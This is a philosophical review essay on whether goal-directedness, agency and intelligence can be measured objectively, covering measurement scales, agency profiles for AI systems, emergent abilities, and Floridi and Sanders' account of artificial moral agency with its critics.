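*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Its most persuasive argument is that experiments can't settle how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. Replacing the cheese with cream cheese or moving it to another maze would each rule out some possibilities, but there would always be finer distinctions left to test.

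They also imagine a maze without cheese, where every way of moving is equally good for getting cheese. MEG is then 0 for every mouse, even a hungry one that is searching hard. MacDermott and colleagues say that a score of 0 means a lack of evidence, and an experimenter could get better evidence by adding cheese. The score would be a problem only if it meant that the mouse had no goal.

In another example, two mice each choose a direction while trying to anticipate the other. The calculations become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. But something can be hard to calculate without being subjective, as weather is.

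Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to find goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. But anyone could have told the two kinds of network apart by giving them examples to classify, so the method missed a real difference in what they had learned.

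Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about fine distinctions still holds, though it proves less than they claim. There may be no fact about whether a mouse wants cheese or food in general, but it can still be a fact that the mouse isn't trying to reach the cat. They conclude that a measurement shows only how a system relates to the framework used to model it, but they accept that such measurements can be useful if researchers are open about their assumptions.

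### Relative without being arbitrary

Velocity is relative to a frame, and physicists still treat it as objective. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second, the passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Neither is the one true velocity, but once the frame is chosen, the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Kagan and colleagues reject frame-dependence because they think it makes agency a property of someone's perspective and not of the system. The example of velocity suggests that agency could depend on a frame and still be an objective property of the system.

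*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly defends a definition of agency that is relative to what counts as outside the system, which states count as objects, and how far ahead the assessor looks. It compares systems only when these choices are the same for all of them, and it denies that the results are an arbitrary effect of the observer.

But velocity is an imperfect model for agency. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another by an exact rule, such as adding 30 in the train example. Abel and colleagues have no such rule because they don't yet have a mathematical definition of a reference frame. Also, the train and the track are equally good frames, but some ways of describing goals are clearly worse than others, so a theory of agency needs a standard for choosing frames. Predictive success, which Abel and colleagues mention as a candidate, is probably the best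 one available, and it gave a clear result for the path that switched balloons.

Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes, and a system's class also depends on which variables the assessor assigns to its rule and which to its state.

Another response is to look for goals that belong to the system itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, define goal-directedness in living things as maintenance that favours the organism's own viability. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that judgments made from the intentional stance may vary with how much agency the observer assumes, and supports theories in which agents determine their own actions and goals. Viability is a natural goal for an amoeba crawling toward food, but it is less suitable for a chess program, which has no life to maintain, or for a person who risks death to save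 a stranger. It also requires a boundary, because someone has to decide whether the thing that must survive is a cell, a body or a colony.

### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook to remember where things are. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, adapt the story to ask what the bearer of intelligence is. Without a notebook, Otto can still walk from his Manhattan hotel to the Metropolitan Museum, though he takes wrong turns and needs the regular street grid to limit how lost he can get. With a notebook he does much better. In the woods, with no notebook and no phone, he can only wander. (Barack and Jaegle call the man with the notebook Notto and the man in the woods Wotto, but their abilities are otherwise the same.)

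Suppose Otto reaches the museum within an hour on 90% of trips with the notebook and 30% without it. If the notebook is part of the system, he has it on every trip and his score is 0.9. If it is part of the environment and is present on half of the test trips, his score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. If it is never present, his score is 0.3. His brain is the same in all three cases. The score depends on where the boundary is drawn and which trips are tested, but anyone who knows the two success rates can convert one score into another, much as velocities can be converted between reference frames.

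Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence always belongs to an agent together with its context. They consider the objection that Otto might need his notebook without it being part of what is intelligent, just as a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen though carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant. They reply that a resource belongs to the intelligent system if the task requires it and other kinds of task don't. Otto needs oxygen for navigation, tennis and mathematics alike, so oxygen is outside the system, while the notebook and the street grid are inside it.

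Oddly, under this rule a compass that helps only with navigation could be part of the system, but a phone that Otto needed for every kind of task could not, although he would depend on it far more. Barack and Jaegle admit that their conditions won't settle every case.

They also infer that we can't compare the intelligence of agents in different contexts. Their example is Fred, an expert maker of stone axes, and George, who pushes buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George's factory produces tools much faster than Fred does, but most of that output isn't due to George. We could compare the two men by removing each one and leaving his equipment in place. The factory would slow down but keep making tools, while Fred's stones and hammers would produce nothing. We could also give both men the same unfamiliar task, with the same equipment and time to learn.

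## What kind of scale these measures give

Once an assessor has chosen a system's goal and boundary, most of the measures so far assign the system a number. Arithmetic on these numbers isn't always meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C isn't twice as hot as one at 30 °C, because zero on the Celsius scale doesn't mean an absence of temperature. Calling one system "twice as intelligent" as another could be a similar mistake. Claiming that intelligence jumps somewhere between a thermostat and a person could also be a mistake, since the jump might come from the assessor's scoring method.

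### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how freely we can change their numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale rates the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10, but any ten rising numbers would work. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also shows which differences are equal. We can multiply all its values by a positive constant and add another constant, which is how we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so we can change only the unit. A plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

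Even averages can mislead on an ordinal scale. Suppose one pair of systems scores 1 and 8 and another pair scores 4 and 4. The first pair has the higher average, 4.5 against 4. Taking the square root of every score keeps the systems in the same order, but the second pair now has the higher average, 2 against 1.9.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they were meant to approximate interval scales. He saw no need to define zero intelligence, because the people psychologists test are all far above it. That is reasonable for IQ, but a comparison that starts with a rock needs a defined zero.

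Statisticians have disputed how much these categories should restrict data analysis. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, criticize their use as a guide for designing statistical software. But even an analyst who ignores the categories when choosing a statistic can't say that one system is "twice as intelligent" as another if an equally good set of numbers would make it three times as intelligent.

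### Is intelligence a quantity at all?

The psychologist Joel Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, distinguishes showing that an attribute is a quantity from building a procedure to estimate it. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that designers of psychological tests build the procedure but only assume that the attribute is a quantity. He partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. By that definition, any consistent scoring rule is a measurement, even if the attribute being scored is not a quantity.

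Some test designers reply that they do check, by comparing real answers with the predictions of their statistical models. In these models, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between a person's ability and the question's difficulty. Michell objects that the designers typically throw out questions that fit badly, and that anyone who tries hard enough can find questions to fit any model, including a purely ordinal one. The designers could answer, correctly, that scientists always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions, but this doesn't help much if the designers never consider giving up this particular hypothesis.

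A method called additive conjoint measurement can test whether an attribute is quantitative using rankings alone. Suppose we rank how well three chess programs, A, B and C, play with one, two or three minutes per move. If playing strength is the sum of an amount due to the program and an amount due to the time, the rankings must meet certain conditions. For example, if A with two minutes plays at least as well as B with one, and B with three minutes plays at least as well as C with two, then A with three minutes must play at least as well as C with one. (This follows from adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides.) A clear exception would count against the claim that strength is such a sum. Heene (2013), in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, reports that such methods have had very little effect on mainstream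 psychology. A later paper, *What are we really measuring?*, judges that psychologists have mostly ignored Michell's critique instead of refuting it.

Alfred Binet had similar doubts about his own intelligence test, writing that its scale gave "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences" rather than a measurement of intelligence. Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, takes him to mean that each level differs from the next in a different way. Prison security may be similar. One prison could be more secure than another because it has a higher wall, and a third more secure still because it has better guards. We could rank the three prisons, but we would have no common unit for the two improvements.

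Michell distinguishes this from a qualitative difference between the things measured. Ice, water and steam differ in kind, but the differences in temperature between them are all of the same sort. So intelligence might be a quantity even if humans can reason about relations and no other animal can. It would not be a quantity if each step from amoeba to human added a different sort of ability, with no common unit.

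Michell's objection applies only indirectly to the measures in the earlier sections. Time and energy are quantities, and information has an exact definition in bits. But nobody has shown that equal differences in search efficiency or empowerment correspond to equal differences in intelligence.

### What zero and "twice" mean

Universal intelligence adds up rewards, so what a score of zero means depends on which rewards are possible. In Legg and Hutter's version, rewards run from 0 to 1 and some environments give them whatever the agent does, so every system scores above zero, even a rock. Allowing punishments makes zero more useful, because it can then be the score of any system that ignores its rewards. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) achieves this with a reference machine on which every program starts with one of two keywords. One keyword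 reverses all the rewards, so each environment has a counterpart with opposite rewards and the same weight. An ordinary chess program scores zero however well it plays, because it would still play to win if winning were punished.

The ratio of two scores depends on where zero is set. In the example with three boxes, the learner scored 0.7875, the policy of always pressing left scored 0.5, and the random policy scored 0.4375. The learner's score is about 1.6 times that of the fixed policy. If zero is set at the random policy's score instead, the learner scores 0.35 and the fixed policy 0.0625, a ratio of 5.6. Using a different reference machine would also change the ratio.

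Universal intelligence can take any value between the scores of two agents. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* with an agent that randomly picks one of the two at the start of each run and acts as that agent throughout. Its score is the average of their scores, weighted by the probability of picking each. For example, mixing the learner and the random policy equally gives 0.6125. The gap between 0.001 and 0.999 in Leike and Hutter's example of heaven and hell therefore exists only for agents that don't choose their first action at random. But most people wouldn't describe an agent that does very well on half its runs and very badly on the rest as moderately intelligent. The proof shows that every intermediate score is possible, but not that ability develops without jumps.

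A search efficiency (K) of zero means doing no better than chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin use a logarithm, so doubling K squares the saving in effort. A system with a K of 2 needs a hundredth of the effort of a blind search, and one with a K of 4 needs a ten-thousandth. The zero point also depends partly on the choice of formula, since the other common formula for the amoeba's blind wandering would lower every amoeba's K by 0.3 on the same trip. A scale whose values can all be shifted by a constant like this is not a ratio scale by Stevens's test. K is an interval scale for any one problem, but even the order of its values may mean little across different problems.

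Empowerment has a better-defined zero, which means that a system's actions make no difference the system can detect. Here too, doubling the number of bits squares the number of results a system can tell apart, so 2 bits correspond to four results and 4 bits to sixteen. If actions never go wrong, empowerment can only be the logarithm of a whole number, so it can't fall between 0 and 1 bit. Errors make values in between possible, such as the 0.53 bits for the lever that did the opposite of what was intended one time in ten.

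Self-change has no agreed unit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best score rose from 20% to 50%, which we could describe as a 2.5-fold increase in its success rate or as only a 1.6-fold reduction in its failure rate, from 80% to 50%.

The table applies these zeros to the five example systems. For universal intelligence, it uses the version with punishments. For search efficiency, it uses each system's usual task, with reaching lower ground as the rock's goal and gravity as a constraint. Self-change is positive if a system's lasting changes to itself help it reach a fixed goal.

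| System | Universal intelligence | Search efficiency | Empowerment | Self-change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Thermostat | Zero | Positive | Positive | Zero |
| Amoeba seeking food | Undefined | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Chess program | Zero | Positive | Positive | Zero |
| Adult human | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive, but undefined if the goal changes |

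The amoeba's universal intelligence is undefined until someone decides which of the chemicals it senses are rewards and which are only observations. The thermostat and the chess program have the same entries, so the signs alone don't distinguish them. The amoeba ranks above the chess program in self-change, though it can't play chess.

The rankings also differ where both entries are positive. The amoeba's estimated K of 2.2 to 2.3 is higher than the maximum of 2 for a person looking for keys in 100 places. A chess program choosing among White's 20 legal first moves has an empowerment of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, if it can see the result of its move, while a person whose only control is an on/off switch has 1 bit. The human has no zeros in the table but doesn't come first on every measure in every situation.

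### Profiles instead of single scores

*Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* lists three conditions for a full ranking. If A exceeds B and B exceeds C, A must exceed C. If A exceeds B, B can't exceed A. Any two different levels must be comparable. A partial order does not require the last condition. When systems are rated on several dimensions, one clearly exceeds another only if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

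Several philosophers have proposed profiles of this sort for AI systems. Leonard Dung's "agency profile", in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), covers goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effects on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each with levels from 0 to 5: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. They rate AlphaGo, two language models and Waymo's self-driving car, and the last column below shows the sum of each system's ratings.

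| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

Claude clearly exceeds ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and the car clearly exceeds AlphaGo. In the other three pairs, neither system clearly exceeds the other. For example, the car is more autonomous than Claude but less general. Adding up their levels puts the car ahead, but the levels are only ordinal, so the first three levels of generality could equally be numbered 1, 2 and 5. Claude's total would then be 15 and the car's 14. No renumbering that keeps the levels in order could put AlphaGo ahead of Claude.

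Even in a profile, a single dimension can still combine different measures into one score. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy rating combines how much a system can change and the kind of environment it acts in. They chose to give the same level, 3, to a system with minor effects in the physical world and to one with complete control of a simulation.

Profiles also become less decisive as they become more complete, because adding a dimension can undo a clear ranking of two systems but can't create one where there was none. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, sort existing tests into five dimensions, including two that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't list separately: learning and adaptation, and temporal coherence, which is consistency of memory, context and intent over time. If learning were added to a profile, a system that gained nothing from experience could lose its clear lead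 over one that learned but was otherwise less capable.

The tests in their compendium use different kinds of scale. In one navigation test, a robot scores 0 if it misses its goal. Otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took, so a route twice as long as necessary scores 0.5. That ratio comes from real distances. Another test gives +1 for the best use of a tool, −0.5 for ignoring a better tool and −1 for misusing one. Misuse counts as twice as bad as ignoring a better tool only because the designers chose those numbers.

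Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, goes further in turning ratings into ratios. He rates an AI system 1, 2 or 3 on each of five traits, such as stable goals and general intelligence, and adds the ratings. He then squares the sum because he thinks the traits reinforce one another. A system with a sum of 10 therefore counts as about twice as "minded" as one with a sum of 7, since 100 ÷ 49 is about 2. Renumbering the same three levels as 0, 1 and 2 would keep the ranking but change the ratio to about six, since the sums would be 5 and 2, and 25 ÷ 4 is about 6.

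A single score is still useful when someone has to make one decision and can justify the weights. For example, a buyer choosing a machine for one job can weight each ability by how much it matters for that job. For a general comparison of intelligence, a profile is less misleading, even if it leaves many pairs of systems unranked.

### Could real numbers be too coarse?

In *The Archimedean trap*, Alexander (2020) argues that real numbers may be unable to measure machine intelligence accurately. His argument relies on the Archimedean property of real numbers, which means that if we keep adding the same positive amount, however small, we eventually pass any given number. He imagines an endless series of machines, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, and another machine significantly more intelligent than all of them. If a significant difference is always at least 1 point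 and the other machine scores 1,000, the series would overtake it after about a thousand steps, even though every machine in the series is supposed to be less intelligent.

The running times of computer programs behave like this. For an input of size n, a program might take n steps, or n², or n³, and so on through every power. A program that takes 2ⁿ steps is slower than any of these once n is large enough. In an earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander proposed using computable ordinals to measure an idealized knower's intelligence. These include the whole numbers and then continue with ω, which is greater than all of them.

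Real numbers can still put Alexander's machines in the right order, for example by scoring the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with the last machine at 1. But the differences between scores would shrink toward zero, making later improvements look trivial. Alexander says only that such a series of machines is plausible. The argument also needs infinitely many machines, so it doesn't apply to five systems or five million. It does give an exact form to the view that no amount of one kind of improvement, such as faster chess, could ever add up to human understanding.

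### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Suppose a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it. If a system gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting a step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

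The improvement from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the chance of completing the task by about 0.11. The improvement from 0.8 to 0.95 is half as large but raises it by 0.49. Someone who recorded only completed tasks would see almost no progress and then a sudden gain, while someone who counted correct steps would see steady progress. Both records are accurate, but completed tasks are the better guide for a user who needs the whole task done, and correct steps show more about how the system changed.

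This effect was central to a dispute about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On some tasks, including arithmetic, models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often created the jump. An arithmetic answer with one wrong digit usually gets no credit. When they gave partial credit for such answers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models improved gradually with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

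In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models long tasks made of simple steps. The models became less accurate as a task went on, partly because their earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely. The formula p¹⁰ is too simple for such models because it assumes that mistakes are independent.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues found another source of jumps in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained many small networks that differed only in their random starting conditions. On some tasks, networks of the same size tended to either succeed or fail, with few in between. The odds of success changed gradually as size increased, but a researcher who trained only one network of each size could see a jump. So even when the scoring rule doesn't cause a jump, luck in training may be part of the cause.

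A claim that intelligence rises suddenly needs at least an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, we may replace the scores with any others in the same order, which can make a gentle rise steep or a steep one gentle. However, if no possible system falls between two levels, stretching the scale smoothly can change the width of that gap but can't close it.

Dividing a smooth quantity into levels also creates jumps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that one could grade a system's impact by a version of empowerment from 0 to 1, with boundaries at 0.33 and 0.67. A system at 0.66 would then share a level with one at 0.34 but not with one at 0.67.

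Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, requires an agent to have five elements: perception, intent, a way of weighing what matters in the situation, constraints on what the system may do, and feedback. A system that entirely lacks one of them is not an agent, however strong it is in the other four. Above that minimum, agency is a matter of degree. A system with four of the elements in full would become an agent as soon as it had any of the fifth, though the sum of its ratings would hardly have changed.

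## Moral agency as a threshold on action and adaptation

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders propose minimum conditions for being an agent, which concern how a system acts on its surroundings and on itself. They consider an agent a moral agent if it can do good or evil, whether or not it has feelings, intentions or free will. By this definition, some computer programs and companies are moral agents. A measure of a system's capacity to act on its surroundings and on itself might therefore show where moral agency begins. Most of their critics agree that machines can do harm but deny that this makes them moral agents.

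### Three conditions for agency

Floridi and Sanders require an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. They require more than an effect on the environment because an earthquake has that too, as Floridi points out in *The Ethics of Information* (2013). A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change its own state without an outside prompt. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes.

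Interactivity means that a system and its surroundings act on each other, which resembles having some empowerment and some plasticity. Autonomy means that the system can change state without an outside prompt, as a person does when they grow hungry in an unchanging room. Adaptability means that it can change its own rules, as a person does when they stop touching hot pans after a burn. This is close to the property that defines Kagan and colleagues' adaptive class. None of the three conditions involves a goal, so a system can meet them all and be bad at everything it does.

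Floridi sorts some examples by what an observer could see in about 30 seconds of video.

| System | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Solar system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Postbox | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Juggernaut (a huge processional vehicle) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

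Only the person in the table is an agent. Some of the other entries are doubtful. It is hard to see how 30 seconds of video could show that the solar system changes its rules. The table also lists the thermostat as adaptable, but Floridi describes a hospital thermostat, which monitors patients and controls a heater, as neither autonomous nor adaptive.

### Levels of abstraction

The video is an example of a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to record. A buyer looking at a used car might record its price and number of owners, while a mechanic records the state of the engine. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, drew partly on computer science for this idea. They hold that something can be an agent only relative to a level of abstraction. Agency therefore depends on a frame of reference, as it does for Abel and colleagues.

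Floridi's main illustration is Menace, a noughts-and-crosses machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It has 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random and makes that move. After a loss, the operator throws away the beads drawn during the game. After a draw, the operator puts each bead back with one more of the same colour, and after a win with three more. Suppose the first box has four beads for each of three opening moves, so that each opening has a 33% chance. The chance of repeating an opening rises to 7 in 15 (47%) after a win and falls to 3 in 11 (27%) after a loss, and with enough games Menace reaches the point where it never loses.

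Someone who watches a single game sees Menace as interactive and autonomous but not adaptable. Someone who sees the results of a whole tournament can tell that its way of playing changes, so at that level it is adaptable and therefore an agent. But someone who can also see the beads and the operating instructions finds one fixed rule that updates the number of beads. At that level, Floridi says, Menace is neither adaptable nor an agent. The same ambiguity between a change of rule and a change of state affects Kagan and colleagues' classes, and in Floridi's account it is part of the theory.

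Menace would therefore stop being an agent for anyone who opened the boxes, though it would play as before. Floridi denies that this makes agency arbitrary, because people choose a level for a purpose and have to justify that purpose. He also warns against denying that a program is a moral agent just because someone can trace its behaviour to its designer, since by the same reasoning neuroscience might one day show that humans are not moral agents either. This is a good argument, but it also counts against his own verdict on Menace, which depends on what the observer knows. A better test would give the same answer however much the observer knew. Even a fully informed observer could distinguish Menace's moves from its learning, because the board changes within a game and the beads change only between games.

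In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Richard Lucas (2012) objects that no level of abstraction is natural, and that the one used to define moral agents is too artificial and too simple. Even if no level is natural, some can suit a purpose better than others, so the objection that this one is too simple is more serious.

### Good and evil as a number

Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as any agent capable of such an action. Floridi asks us to imagine watching a video of two agents, H and W, in a hospital. Both respond to a patient's condition, make flexible decisions, and revise their procedures after successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine, but the video doesn't show which. Floridi concludes that anyone who can't tell which is the human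 should count both as moral agents.

The example shows that these observations don't distinguish the human from the machine, but the two may still differ in important ways. A video of a nurse giving a patient the wrong drug might look the same whether the nurse misread the label or meant to kill the patient, so a court would look for other evidence.

To judge whether a moral agent is good or evil, Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function, f, which turns the observations at any time t into a number. The agent is good if

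f(observations at time t) ≤ tolerance, for every t

and evil if the number ever exceeds the tolerance. One of Floridi's examples is an email filter that learns its user's preferences. Its number is the percentage of messages that it wrongly blocks or wrongly lets through. If it makes 60 mistakes in 5,000 messages, the number is 1.2%. The filter is good if the tolerance is 2% and evil if the tolerance is 1%. People set the tolerance by making an ethical judgment, so the formula applies a moral standard but does not supply one.

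A blocked newsletter counts as much toward the percentage as a blocked cancer diagnosis. An increase from 1.99% to 2.01% can also turn a good filter into an evil one. More importantly, this threshold separates good conduct from bad but doesn't determine which systems are moral agents, since the same calculation would work for a filter that never learns. Moral agency begins where a system meets the three conditions and can do good or harm. That threshold is so low that a learning email filter crosses it as soon as a lost message could hurt somebody.

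Such a filter also poses a problem for another part of Floridi's theory. He dismisses the idea of a moral agent that could not also be a moral patient, because it would have to be supernatural, like a god that affects the world but is never affected by it. Most people would say that nobody can wrong an email filter, which would make it this kind of agent. Floridi avoids the problem only because he thinks everything that exists, including a computer file, has at least a little moral worth.

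### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or bad result if it is the source of that result. It is responsible, and deserves praise or blame, only if it also has the right intentional states, such as knowing what it is doing. They therefore don't claim that anyone should blame an email filter. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, so Floridi considers him accountable but not responsible. He says the same of HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, unless HAL has a mental life.

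This distinction is useful when many people contribute to a program. Several teams may write it using other companies' components, and it may then change through learning. Floridi and Sanders had already argued in *Artificial Evil* that harm by autonomous software fits neither traditional category of evil: moral evil, such as war, or natural evil, such as earthquakes. If the program counts as the source of the harm, people can correct, disconnect or delete it without first deciding whom to blame.

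But "accountable" is a misleading word for this, since it usually means having to answer for one's actions. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) calls Floridi and Sanders's position a "strong claim about moral responsibility", though the two were trying to avoid making one. Floridi's own usage is also inconsistent. He says that an agent can't be responsible for something without being accountable for it, but also that the parents of an adult serial killer may be responsible for their son's behavior without being accountable for it, and that engineers may be in the same position. These statements are consistent only if responsibility covers different things in each case. The parents can be responsible for their son's upbringing, since they were its source, while he is the source of the killings. Engineers can similarly be responsible for designing and releasing a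 program that later does harm by itself.

### Goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi discusses four reasons for denying that machines are moral agents: they have no goals, no intentional states, no freedom and no responsibility. He answers the objection about goals by pointing out that many machines already behave in goal-directed ways, so requiring moral agents to have goals would not exclude them. This reply works if a system has a goal whenever ascribing one helps to predict its behaviour. It doesn't answer someone who thinks that a moral agent's goals must be its own and not its designer's.

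According to the objection about intentional states, a moral agent must mean to do what it does. Floridi replies that nobody can reliably look inside another mind, so a judgment should depend on what people can observe. He adds that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would still treat humans as moral agents even if humans turned out to have no thoughts or feelings. But intentions can matter even if they are hard to detect. Consequentialists also don't have to call everything that causes good or bad results, such as a flooding river, a moral agent.

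Floridi says that machines are free in the sense that their behaviour is not fully determined. He argues that they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and that they could have chosen differently because they are informed, interactive, autonomous and adaptable. This is his weakest reply. Menace could have made a different move only because the operator could have drawn a different bead, and a roulette wheel is free in the same way.

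The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems have moral importance but are not moral agents, because they lack mental states, including intentions to act. In a passage quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Johnson calls intending to act "the locus of freedom" because it explains how agents with identical beliefs and desires can behave differently. Two copies of Menace with identical beads can also behave differently, but only by chance. Johnson's point therefore succeeds against the claim that unpredictability gives machines the freedom a moral agent needs, but it doesn't show that machines can't be the source of harm.

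### Is a moral agent always a responsible one?

Floridi thinks only the objection about responsibility has real strength. He agrees that scolding a phone app would be ridiculous, but he denies that moral language is only about responsibility, since parents correct small children who are not yet responsible for what they do. He also counts search-and-rescue dogs as moral agents, although the search that saves lives is only a game to them.

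Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, defends a more demanding and more traditional account. A moral agent must know right from wrong, which requires having concepts such as "good" and "obligatory" and understanding basic principles, such as that it is wrong to intentionally harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. This is why we don't punish people whose psychosis prevents them from understanding the moral character of their actions. According to Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Himma also requires free choice, and holds that both free choice and moral knowledge depend on consciousness.

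These are plausible conditions for responsibility, and Floridi and Sanders already accept that the machines they discuss aren't responsible. The remaining disagreement is whether something accountable but not responsible should count as a moral agent. Ordinary usage favours Himma. A one-year-old who pulls a cat's tail is interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and causes harm, but few people would call the child a moral agent yet. Brey (2014) offers a better term for such cases, "moral factor", which covers anything in a network of people and things that has moral implications. He presents it as an alternative to attributing moral agency to artifacts. The term keeps Floridi and Sanders's useful observation that a program can be an important source of good or harm, without suggesting that the program resembles a person.

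### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a moral agent must be sentient, or able to feel pleasure and pain. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experiences. Moral zombies would give to charity, keep promises and betray friends without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz accepts that they could do good and harm, but denies that this would make them moral agents, since hurricanes can also do good and harm.

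She argues that only a being that has felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it, and that a being that feels nothing can't value anything, though it might contain a list of "values" with numbers attached. Such a being therefore can't act for moral reasons, so it is neither morally responsible nor autonomous in the sense that matters for morality. For example, a robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but the person's aching arms would not be a reason for the robot, which would only be following an instruction.

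Véliz also rejects Floridi and Sanders's definition of autonomy, because tornadoes can operate without human help. This shows that autonomy in their sense is not enough for agency. It doesn't refute their whole definition of agency, which also requires adaptability, because a tornado doesn't obviously change its own rules. Menace is a better counterexample to the claim that the three conditions together are enough for moral agency. At the level of a tournament, it meets all three. Playing it for money would let it hurt someone, but it is a set of matchboxes and doesn't understand what losing money means.

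The first step is the least certain. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, yet they can understand that it is wrong to burn somebody, so understanding a particular harm doesn't require having felt it. Véliz could answer that these people know other kinds of suffering, such as grief and fear, so their case doesn't show that a being with no feelings could understand harm. It is hard to test how far this understanding can extend beyond one's own experience, because every clear example of a moral agent so far is also sentient.

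Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it. This is harder to maintain now that users can often change what a chatbot does by explaining why a request is harmful. Véliz could still say that the chatbot treats the explanation as one more instruction. That defence depends entirely on the claim about feeling, because the chatbot's behaviour no longer shows whether it is responding to reasons or following instructions.

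### Programs that change themselves

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008) examines whether a program that rewrites its own rules takes over some of its designer's responsibility. It compares a user's view of a program with its designer's view, using an imagined table that controls what the program does. If the program can't modify the table, its designer can see that it differs from a human. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such a program isn't a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. If the program can modify the whole table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions, the designer still has strong moral responsibility.

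The conclusion about fixed tables conflicts with Floridi and Sanders, because a program with a large enough fixed table could seem adaptable to a user who couldn't see the table. The designer's view is better for most moral questions. After an accident, investigators look inside the machine because the best way to prevent another accident depends on how the machine works.

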